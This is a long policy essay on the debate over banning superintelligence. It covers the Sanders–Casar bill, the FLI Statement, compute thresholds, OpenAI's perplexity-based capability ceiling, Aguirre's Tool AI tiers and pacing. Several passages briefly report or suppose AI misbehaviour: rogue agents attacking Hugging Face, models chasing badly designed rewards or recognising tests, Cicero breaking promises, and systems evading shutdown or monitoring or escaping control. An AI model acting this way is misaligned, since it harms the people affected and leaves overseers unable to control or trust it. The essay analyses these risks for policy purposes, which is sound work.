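Institutions can also survive in name after people can no longer use them as they once did. Conti is still legally free to assign student essays, for example, but he thinks it is pointless because so many students have AI write them. He blames the way powerful technologies spread. Fifteen years ago only about a third of Americans with a mobile phone had a smartphone, while today many jobs and universities effectively require one, even from people who wish it had never been invented. He expects something similar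 to happen to driving. Once self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, insurers may charge so much that few people can afford to drive, even if no government bans it. A superintelligence could obey each person separately and still produce changes that most of them would have voted against.

In Miller's example, the machine's obedience makes the problem worse. People learn patience from a husband or wife who has needs and sometimes says no, whereas a machine that does whatever its user wants would teach them impatience. Miller fears a machine that takes the spouse's place, but he accepts some uses of AI in romance. He advises a matchmaking company that uses a specialised AI to help people find a spouse.

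The objections about authorship and ways of life therefore still hold, but mostly against particular uses. A country could accept the cures and keep superintelligence out of its classrooms and cabinet meetings. Anyone who wants to ban a safe superintelligence must also show that people would be unable to limit its use. Conti's smartphone example is some evidence for that, though societies have limited other tempting technologies, including cloning, which Conti mentions.

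The same reasoning applies to AI that people already use. Conti accepts this, and wants both to end the pursuit of superintelligence and to restrict AI that imitates human personality and competes with human writers and artists. He imagines someone who treasures her dead grandmother's letters and then learns that a chatbot might have written them, a loss that does not require superintelligence. Sanders likewise complains that people are no longer the only users of language. But Sanders and many other technological conservatives would ban only superintelligence or pause only the most advanced systems. If they rely on this argument, they need to explain why they would not also restrict ordinary chatbots.

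### Growth and capitalism

James Pethokoukis, who wants AI as fast as possible, answered Conti in August with *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI* (Pethokoukis, 2026). He wrote that he "couldn't disagree more" with the idea that conservatives should oppose current or future advances in AI, and pointed to his own book on the subject. In the book, he argues that economic growth has given ordinary people longer lives and more choices, and that a society that stops growing turns to fighting over what it has. On this view, conservatives who want to preserve a free and prosperous country should welcome the technology most likely to keep it prosperous.

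Pethokoukis also quoted a description of Compact as a magazine that favours redistribution and central planning. Conti's essay hardly fits that description, since he defends markets and wants property spread as widely as possible. He thinks superintelligence would end capitalism because most people would get their income from the government instead of from market wages. He cites David Hume, who thought that property rules would be useless in a world of "profuse abundance".

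A supporter of growth can use Hume's point against Conti by arguing that if property exists to manage scarcity, nobody has reason to regret losing it when scarcity ends. Conti answers that the early defenders of capitalism also valued it because they thought commerce made people honest, reliable and independent. His argument against Pethokoukis therefore depends on whether people would become worse if they no longer had to earn a living. No whole society has tried this, though aristocracies, the nearest example, produced both scholars and people who wasted their lives.

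### The case for surpassing human nature

Transhumanists deny that present human nature deserves this protection. In "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005), Bostrom argued that beings with much greater abilities than ours could have dignity, and that granting it to them would not reduce ours. He also thought that people have partly shaped human nature themselves. A hunter-gatherer would find modern life, with its books and vaccines, about as strange as we would find the lives of our enhanced descendants. Human nature also includes dementia and childhood cancer, and few religious people object to curing those. Anyone who wants to stop improving people at this point has to pass Bostrom and Ord's reversal test.

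This is a good argument for improving people, but a much weaker one for replacing them. A woman who takes a drug that doubles her memory is still there to enjoy the result. If humanity died out and a digital species took its place, no person would have become more intelligent. Altman's two alternatives, merging and fading away, differ in whether people survive to benefit, though it is unclear whether a human mind copied into a computer would be the same person or a replica. A transhumanist who cares about people has as much reason as the pope to oppose a successor that does not include them.

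Sanders blurs this distinction from the other side. His examples of transhumanism include Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, whose first patients were paralysed and use the device to control a computer. He also includes Amodei's remark that AI models might be conscious, which a person can believe without wanting machines to replace anybody. He cites polling in which 73% of Americans feared that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but that figure doesn't show how many would object to a safe superintelligence.

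### Ways of life that earlier machines ended

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, compared AI to the Industrial Revolution in his reply to Compact. Railways and factories also destroyed ways of life, but few people now want to go back to weaving by hand. Ball said of the Industrial Revolution that "much of it was done to people rather than by them", but that it turned out for the better. He added that a reasonable person could have opposed it at the time.

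The comparison is especially awkward for Miller because the family he wants to protect, with a wage-earning husband, became a common ideal only after industry moved work out of the home. Many earlier families worked together on a farm or at a loom, and if opponents of the factory had won, Miller's tradition might never have existed.

Conti replies that earlier machines made particular tasks more efficient, while AI companies are trying to surpass people at all creative and intellectual work. He also thinks people underestimate how much hardship the earlier changes caused. He has a point, since the weavers who lost their livelihoods did not live to enjoy the benefits. And the people who now call the Industrial Revolution a success grew up in the world it made. People born after a superintelligence might be just as content, but that would be weak evidence that nothing valuable had been lost,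 because they would never have known what came before.

Still, the weavers' grandchildren did find other work, as clerks, engineers and nurses. People could do so again if a superintelligence left some work that only people could do, or that people wanted only from other people, perhaps nursing, teaching or the priesthood. If Miller is right that machines would take every new job as well, the history of earlier machines would be little reassurance, because there would be no such work to move to.

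## Proposals to ban superintelligence

People who fear only a loss of control will want a ban on superintelligence to end when developers solve that problem, while people who object even to a safe superintelligence will want the ban to stay in force. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition that would last at least until two conditions were met. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban superintelligence permanently.

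### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Development would remain prohibited at least until two conditions are met: most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it controllable, and the project has "strong public buy-in".

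Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the best-known scientists to sign the statement. Other early signatories included Stuart Russell, Steve Bannon, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Mike Mullen, a former head of the American armed forces. More than 100,000 people later added their names, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. In early 2026, Sanders drew on the statement for an earlier bill to halt the building of data centres. The bill's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), cites it alongside warnings from Musk and Amodei.

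The wording helps explain how such different people could sign. The ban would have to stay in place until both conditions are met, but it would not have to end then, so someone who wants a permanent ban can sign too.

The first condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not just that it could be. Aguirre's concession that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory would not be enough. Scientists would also need confidence in the companies building it, including their willingness to take care while competing with one another.

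The Statement does not specify who counts as a scientist or how many must agree. Many of the leading experts on advanced AI are employed by companies that would profit from lifting the ban. One possible judge is a body like the International AI Safety Report's panel, which Bengio chairs and which reviews the evidence on AI risks for governments. On any reasonable count, researchers are far from agreement today. In a 2023 survey of about 2,800 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, which is millions of times the yearly risk Russell would accept.

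Public buy-in is even harder to measure. An opinion poll, a referendum and a vote in a legislature could all give different answers, and the Statement does not specify whether Americans could consent on behalf of Indians or Nigerians. Haggstrom's demand for a solid majority of the world's population is one possible answer to the question of whose support counts. The Statement also doesn't specify how long support would have to last. A company might, for example, win a majority for only a month after announcing a cure for cancer.

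The second condition gives a say to people who object for reasons other than danger. If scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be safe but most voters still didn't want one, the ban would stay in place.

A critic could object that nobody can meet the first condition without breaking the ban, since the best evidence about a superintelligence would come from building one. Developers could still offer mathematical proofs, a detailed understanding of how their systems work, and results from weaker systems. If this evidence never persuaded most scientists, the conditional ban would be permanent in practice. A technological conservative would accept this outcome because they place the burden of proof on the builder.

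### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios. He and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it three weeks later, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between their first summary and the announcement of 23 September. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have banned AGI too, since an AGI matches people at most cognitive work. The announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes superintelligence as AI that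 "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A system that only equalled people would not meet this part of the definition.

Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government. This test is based on what a system could do, regardless of its goals or who uses it. Casar said he was worried about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI".

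Neither test depends on whether people can control the system. Developers would break the law even if they convinced every scientist that their superintelligence was safe. A permanent ban of this kind therefore needs a justification beyond the fear that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced AI", defined by the amount of computing used in training. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

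The pause is also a conditional prohibition, but its conditions are administrative. A president who wanted fast AI development could fill the department with sympathisers and end the pause with weak rules, while one who opposed AI could prolong it for years by leaving posts empty.

After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that they would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would monitor advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to evade a shutdown command. It could also order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or make it inoperable, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

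The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence someone built. This power would be useful against a system still under control in a laboratory, but if opponents are right about superintelligence, it would probably be too late to destroy one that had escaped.

The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify its own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Good described this process as the route from AGI to superintelligence, so the ban on precursors is meant to stop it before it produces superintelligence.

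Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other people could be barred from the AI industry for ten years. A company could lose the assets and intellectual property involved, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forcing the company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

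The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using export controls to keep others from building it.

Some AI company employees support the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, also supports it. He thought a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", though his reason would support a conditional ban equally well.

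Both bills were still in committee in November and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders plans to reintroduce his in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", so the bill would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

### What a computing threshold catches

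The Standard reports that the House bill would apply the pause to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, and that the secretary of the new department would adjust this threshold each year. Stan gives the same figure from the sponsors' summary.

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start, using the formula

C = 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from the way developers train such models. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

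Two of the Llama models that Meta released in 2024 fall on either side of the line:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | At or above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The smaller model would have crossed the threshold if Meta had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. The larger model was two years old when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, so the threshold covers much more than the newest systems.

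Other laws and bills use similar figures for milder purposes. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would protect developers from some legal liability if their models exceed 10²⁶ operations or $100 million in computing costs. A crude measure does less harm in these rules than in one that makes developers stop work.

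Training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do, partly because developers now get more from each operation. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024, with wide uncertainty, that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model as good as one that needed 10²⁵ operations could be trained two years later with about 1.3 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold.

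The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model on most benchmarks, although Meta had used more than eleven times as much computing.

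Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training. They can let it reason for longer before it answers, which uses computing power that a training threshold does not count. They can train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's ability with less computing power. They can also train a model on problems with checkable answers, a kind of training that the simple formula leaves out.

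The secretary could lower the threshold as efficiency improves. But if efficiency kept improving at the rate Epoch estimates, the threshold would have to fall by about 65% every year to keep covering models of the same capability. After three years it would be around 4 × 10²³ operations, and the rule would begin to cover much smaller developers.

Regulators can measure computing power before a model exists, but they can test its abilities only afterward. The largest training runs also need buildings full of chips, which are hard to hide. A computing threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which projects officials should examine first, but a poor measure of which systems are dangerous.

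### Hard cases for the definitions

The ban on superintelligence does not depend on the threshold, so it could still apply to a small model. It depends on how the law defines superintelligence. The Sanders bill requires either broad superiority or the power to disempower humanity. An earlier bill, Senator Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI, instead requires a superintelligence to have "all of the characteristics" on a list. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, these include operating autonomously for long periods, matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains, and potentially modifying itself to get around human control.

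The table applies the three definitions to some difficult cases, using the September 23 wording of the Sanders bill.

| System | Statement of 2025 | Hawley's bill | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman at mathematics only | Not superintelligence | Not superintelligence | Only if it could disempower humanity |
| Equal to people at most cognitive work | Not superintelligence | Only if it is also autonomous and could escape control | Only if it could disempower humanity |
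| Far better than people at almost everything, but only answers questions | Superintelligence | Probably not | Superintelligence |
| Thousands of ordinary agents working together | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

A system that surpassed every mathematician but could do nothing else would be legal under any of these definitions, unless its mathematics was dangerous. For example, it might find a quick way to break the encryption that protects banks and armies, which could give its owner enormous power. But the system would still need people or other software to use the method, and a court would have to decide whether the system or its owner had the ability to disempower humanity. The system might also invent better ways to train AI. The Standard reports that the bill would restrict systems that could help create a superintelligence, so this ability might also make an AI mathematician illegal.

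The ban's scope also depends heavily on how regulators count domains. If mathematics is one domain, a system that only does mathematics does not meet the test of being superior in most domains. Stan describes the bill as covering "domains or tasks", and if algebra, geometry and statistics were listed as separate tasks, the same system would come closer to meeting the test.

The question-answering system resembles Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which he hopes could help people control other AI. If it became far more capable than people, the Sanders bill would still ban it, and the Statement would ban it until its two conditions were met. Hawley's definition probably wouldn't cover it, which is a disadvantage if Bengio's critics are right that a short program could turn it into an agent.

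A ban on superintelligence is hardest to apply to many ordinary systems working together, because lawmakers must decide what counts as one system. If a company runs a thousand agents, each good at one profession and useless at the rest, none is superhuman in most domains, but together they might be. This scenario is less far-fetched given that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to work separately.

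If a ban on superintelligence applied only to individual agents, a developer could build a superintelligence from agents that are each legal. But if the ban also covered groups of agents, a company might break it by accident when its customers connected their agents. The law could treat agents as a single system when they share a goal and can pass work to one another. This rule would still not cover the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because separate companies' systems would share no goal.

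### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Sanders defended his bill on the Senate floor on 2 December, calling AI a "national emergency". Amodei had already announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Sanders said recent failures in banking, air travel and email, and attacks by "rogue" AI agents, could be signs of worse to come. He also quoted Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within a few decades, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

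He compared AI companies with toy manufacturers and restaurants, which authorities stop when their products make people ill. This is a good argument for requiring approval before anyone releases advanced AI, but not for a permanent ban, because a restaurant can reopen once it has cleaned its kitchen.

One objection is that Congress should not ban something that may never exist. Sanders accepts that the fears may be misplaced, but says he would "rather be safe than sorry", according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. One precedent for an early ban dates from 1995, when governments agreed to prohibit lasers designed to permanently blind soldiers, which no army had yet used in war. But a blinding laser is easy to recognise and has little other use, whereas the research that leads to superintelligence also produces better translation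 and medical tools.

If superintelligence is impossible, banning it would sacrifice almost no benefits. The pause would still sacrifice some, because it would stop work on systems that people can build now. Opponents who doubt that superintelligence will ever arrive therefore have a better argument against the pause than against the ban.

A second objection is that the bill is too vague. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have long beaten people at particular tasks, so regulators would have to decide when improvement across enough abilities became unacceptable. They would also have to decide which people to compare AI with. The Statement uses the phrase "all humans", but the sponsors' summaries refer only to human performance. Today's chatbots might already qualify if that means the performance of an average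 adult, who knows little law, chemistry or Portuguese, but they do not if it means that of the best expert in each field.

This matters more when a mistake can lead to prison. American courts can strike down criminal laws that ordinary people cannot understand. The approval process partly addresses this problem, since a company whose plans the department had accepted would know they were allowed. A prison sentence would also require recklessness, which usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Congress could remove much of the remaining doubt by naming the comparison group and the tests.

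Critics also say that the bill would apply to products already on sale. Casar replied that it would not pause all AI. Tom's Guide agrees that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but expects the next generation of chatbots to arrive more slowly. A specialised system for reading X-rays would usually need far less than 10²⁵ operations and could continue as before.

Casar's reply works less well for general-purpose models. Under the pause as The Standard describes it, a hospital could keep using a large model already on the market, but nobody could adapt it to the hospital's records. Even a developer that found a dangerous fault might need an exemption to retrain the model. The rule on precursor characteristics could apply more widely. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, an AI that negotiated with people in the board game Diplomacy, sometimes broke its promises to them. Almost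 any modern chatbot can bluff if a user asks it to. Unless the law specifies how much deception is too much, it could ban harmless products along with dangerous ones.

The AI companies could object that they already set their own limits. OpenAI, for example, proposes a capability ceiling that would rise as safety methods improve. Casar answered that voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry". The sponsors also complained in September that companies had promised to stop if their systems became unsafe but had done little about it. Anthropic's later halt weakens that complaint, but the company could resume work whenever it chose, and its decision does not bind its rivals.

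Some in the industry would accept a mandatory pause only if other countries also agreed to one. This objection applies equally to conditional and permanent bans.

A permanent ban would give companies less reason to find out how to control a superintelligence. Under a conditional ban, the first company to solve that problem could hope to profit from the solution. Companies would also be tempted to exaggerate their progress and press scientists and politicians to declare the conditions met. They could still press a later Congress to repeal a permanent ban, but they would have to win a public vote in both houses instead of persuading a panel of experts.

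## Capability ceilings, slower development and AI kept as a tool

A permanent ban would stay in force no matter how much people learned about controlling superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre would prohibit only the most dangerous combination of abilities. OpenAI has proposed a capability ceiling that would rise as safety methods improve. Anthropic's chief executive wants companies to keep building more capable AI, but more slowly.

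### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task and adapting to new ones) and intelligence (competence at cognitive work), all at or above the level of the most capable people. He thinks "human-level AI" is a poor definition because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. His definition is narrower than the usual one, since a machine that matched people at most cognitive work but only answered questions would not qualify.

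If a system lacks one of these properties, people still have a role. Someone has to give a system without autonomy its next task, a system without generality can't take over a whole job, and people can outthink a system without much intelligence. Aguirre argues that people are so effective because they combine all three, so a machine that also combined them could replace people entirely. He uses the term Tool AI for powerful systems that don't combine all three and that their makers keep as controllable as their capability requires.

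He would regulate AI in tiers. In the upper tiers, developers would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The table applies his tiers to three systems.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High | None before training; possibly a safety case for risky uses |
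| A chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High | Registration before training; a safety case and independent audits before release |
| An agent that runs research projects for weeks unaided | High | High | High | Government approval of a safety plan before training; before release, guarantees that include an off switch nobody can remove |

He would also set hard caps on computing, which countries could raise only by international agreement. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The training cap is meant to limit how powerful a system becomes, and the running cap is meant to limit how fast it operates.

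Both caps allow more than they appear to. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so the running cap would let it produce 50 million tokens a second, about as much text as 15 million people talking at once. The training cap is a hundred times higher than the threshold in the Sanders bill. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, showing that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. On its own, the training cap would therefore have allowed most of them, and it would become looser every year as developers got more out of each operation, so most of the restriction would have to come from the tiers.

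Aguirre would also impose strict liability on anyone who built or operated a system with all three properties, so they would have to pay for damage even if they had taken reasonable care. Several companies could each be liable for the full amount, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Weak, narrow or passive systems would remain under ordinary liability, so a patient harmed because a narrow tool misread an X-ray would usually have to prove that someone was at fault.

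This liability gives companies a financial reason to build tools instead of agents. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit, so liability could only supplement the caps.

Aguirre is open to humanity one day lifting the prohibition and building more independent systems, but only by a deliberate, collective decision and once it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

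### Tools that turn into agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that a very capable AI could be kept as a tool like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driver to follow it. In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied that agents would outcompete tools because they can act without waiting for a person and can learn faster by choosing which experiments to run.

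Waiting for human checks can slow a task more than people expect. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a tool works out each step in one second, and a person takes 30 seconds to check each one. An agent working alone would finish in under two minutes, while the tool and its supervisor would need about 52 minutes. A company could ask the person to check only steps that are hard to undo, but it would need to know in advance which steps those were.

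People can also build a general system by connecting narrow tools. For example, a company might link a program that reads contracts, another that makes payments and a third that writes emails, so that one program's output sets the next one's task. Together, they could run much of an office. Aguirre wants people to combine tools into more sophisticated systems, but under human oversight. His essay also notes that AI companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent", which is a reason to doubt that the oversight would last.

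Aguirre's liability rules partly address the objection that a short program can turn a question-answering model into an agent. To count as passive, a system must have little ability to carry out complex tasks by itself, even after modest modification. Such a model would probably fail this test and lose the exemption for passive systems. This answers the objection for general models, but only by treating them as agents from the start. AlphaFold would still count as a tool, because no short program could turn it into a general-purpose agent. So the scheme works best for narrow AI, and it would be much stricter with today's general-purpose chatbots than the phrase "Tool AI" suggests.

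In a November 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on superintelligence, called for "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people. He wanted systems built for particular problems, within limits and without a high degree of autonomy. One of his examples was medical diagnosis. A Microsoft system had solved 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors, who had to work without colleagues or reference books.

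A superhuman diagnostician would fit into Aguirre's scheme as a narrow tool. But a year later, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Suleyman was looking forward to "safe, contained, and aligned AGI in the next few years". By then Microsoft had also trained MAI-2, a general model that scored in the same range as one of OpenAI's recent models on one measure of prediction. Suleyman's goal had moved from specialised systems towards the general systems that Aguirre wants to prevent.

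### OpenAI's movable ceiling

By October 2026, people in the industry were discussing a limit on how intelligent AI may become. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that the idea was gaining support at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and non-profit groups. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman adopted a version of it in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

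Their essay sets out two principles. Developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and these limits can change over time. Developers should also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold.

The limits exist because even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it were far beyond human understanding. This is a significant concession from a company that wants to build superintelligence, because it means solving alignment would not be enough.

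In a post that NDTV Profit reproduces, Altman wrote that the limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety measures and as "human capabilities grow". He did not explain how to measure those capabilities. If a person working with an AI assistant counts as more capable, every improvement in AI would also raise the limits, and they would restrict very little.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, which it says has declined. But a developer might see exactly what a system was planning and still be unable to stop it, so passing this test would establish only part of controllability.

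Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal did not specify a first limit, a timetable, who would check compliance, or a penalty for breaking the rules. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

### What perplexity measures

OpenAI had proposed a measure for the ceiling eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Its score depends on the probabilities p₁, p₂, … that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

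log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to this power, and lower scores are better.

Suppose a model reads the line of code "return x + 1" as four tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity is

(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4 = 1.04

and its perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

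OpenAI publishes scores based on the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct token, and lower scores are better. Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's recent models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at a score of 0.76.

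Pachocki argues that a gain of ten percentage points matters because important new abilities have appeared as the score fell, and nobody knew in advance which they would be. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. He also thinks AI could produce a rapid series of basic improvements in training as soon as 2027. He therefore argues that developers should agree on a score they will not go below until they have better ways to monitor models, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

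In thezvi's view, the mathematical results do not show that better prediction caused the new ability, because the models were improving in many other ways at the same time. Pachocki's plan also has the same gaps as OpenAI's later essay. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the plan does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

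### Comparing one laboratory with another

Two models can predict equally well and still get different scores, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose another company's model reads "return x + 1" as two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/8. Both models give the whole line a probability of 1/64, but the second has a log-perplexity of 2.08, twice that of the first.

Suleyman suggests solving this by measuring bits per byte, which divides the score by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens. A probability of 1/64 is six bits, and the line is 12 bytes long, so both models would score 0.5.

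That would not solve the problem of which text to use. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of their training. A model trained mostly on books might do badly on this sample even if it were just as intelligent as OpenAI's. OpenAI let Microsoft use the sample, and MAI-2 scored 0.819 (lower is better), but other companies have no access. If OpenAI published the code, rivals could train on it and lower their scores without making their models more capable.

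Perplexity is also a poor measure for a ceiling that OpenAI defines relative to people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people play a next-token prediction game and found that they did worse than even a small language model of the time. By this measure, AI surpassed people before ChatGPT existed. Perplexity can be used to rank models, but not to measure how far ahead of people they are at science, strategy or persuasion.

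Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects more broadly that nobody has established that intelligence comes in amounts. It quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that "Intelligence is what the tests test". A ceiling could work without settling this, since its measure only needs to rise reliably with the danger, though perplexity might not do that.

### Improving without a better score

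Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which it learns to do in pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to reason, write programs and carry out tasks. Kaplan (2026) objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage can make a model far more capable while its perplexity stays the same.

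IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which was much more capable. Mint's *Explained* lists this among four weaknesses that Pachocki himself had admitted. Another is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. He expects that as models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in intelligence, so a ceiling set at slightly too low a score could permit much more intelligent models.

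A ceiling on perplexity could still slow AI development. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast (35% to 75%) as it did among the best models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a ceiling could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply to them so exactly, partly because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

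Kaplan thinks this shift could be dangerous because badly designed rewards teach models to chase scores, much as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. In Anthropic's automated audits, models with more pretraining misbehaved less, though they may have been better at recognising a test. IT之家 reports that he would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors stationed inside companies. A combination would be harder to cheat than a single number, but it would also give companies more to dispute.

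### Pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it or setting an upper bound. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) contrasts it with a pause, which he thinks would leave people worse off when development resumed. Under pacing, a government or an industry chooses a speed and adjusts it according to how well institutions are coping. Leicht thinks the biggest problem is that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice.

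ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that delaying releases for safety testing does not by itself slow AI development, because a company can keep improving its models in private. To slow development, the company would have to restrict an input, such as computing power or the use of AI to do AI research.

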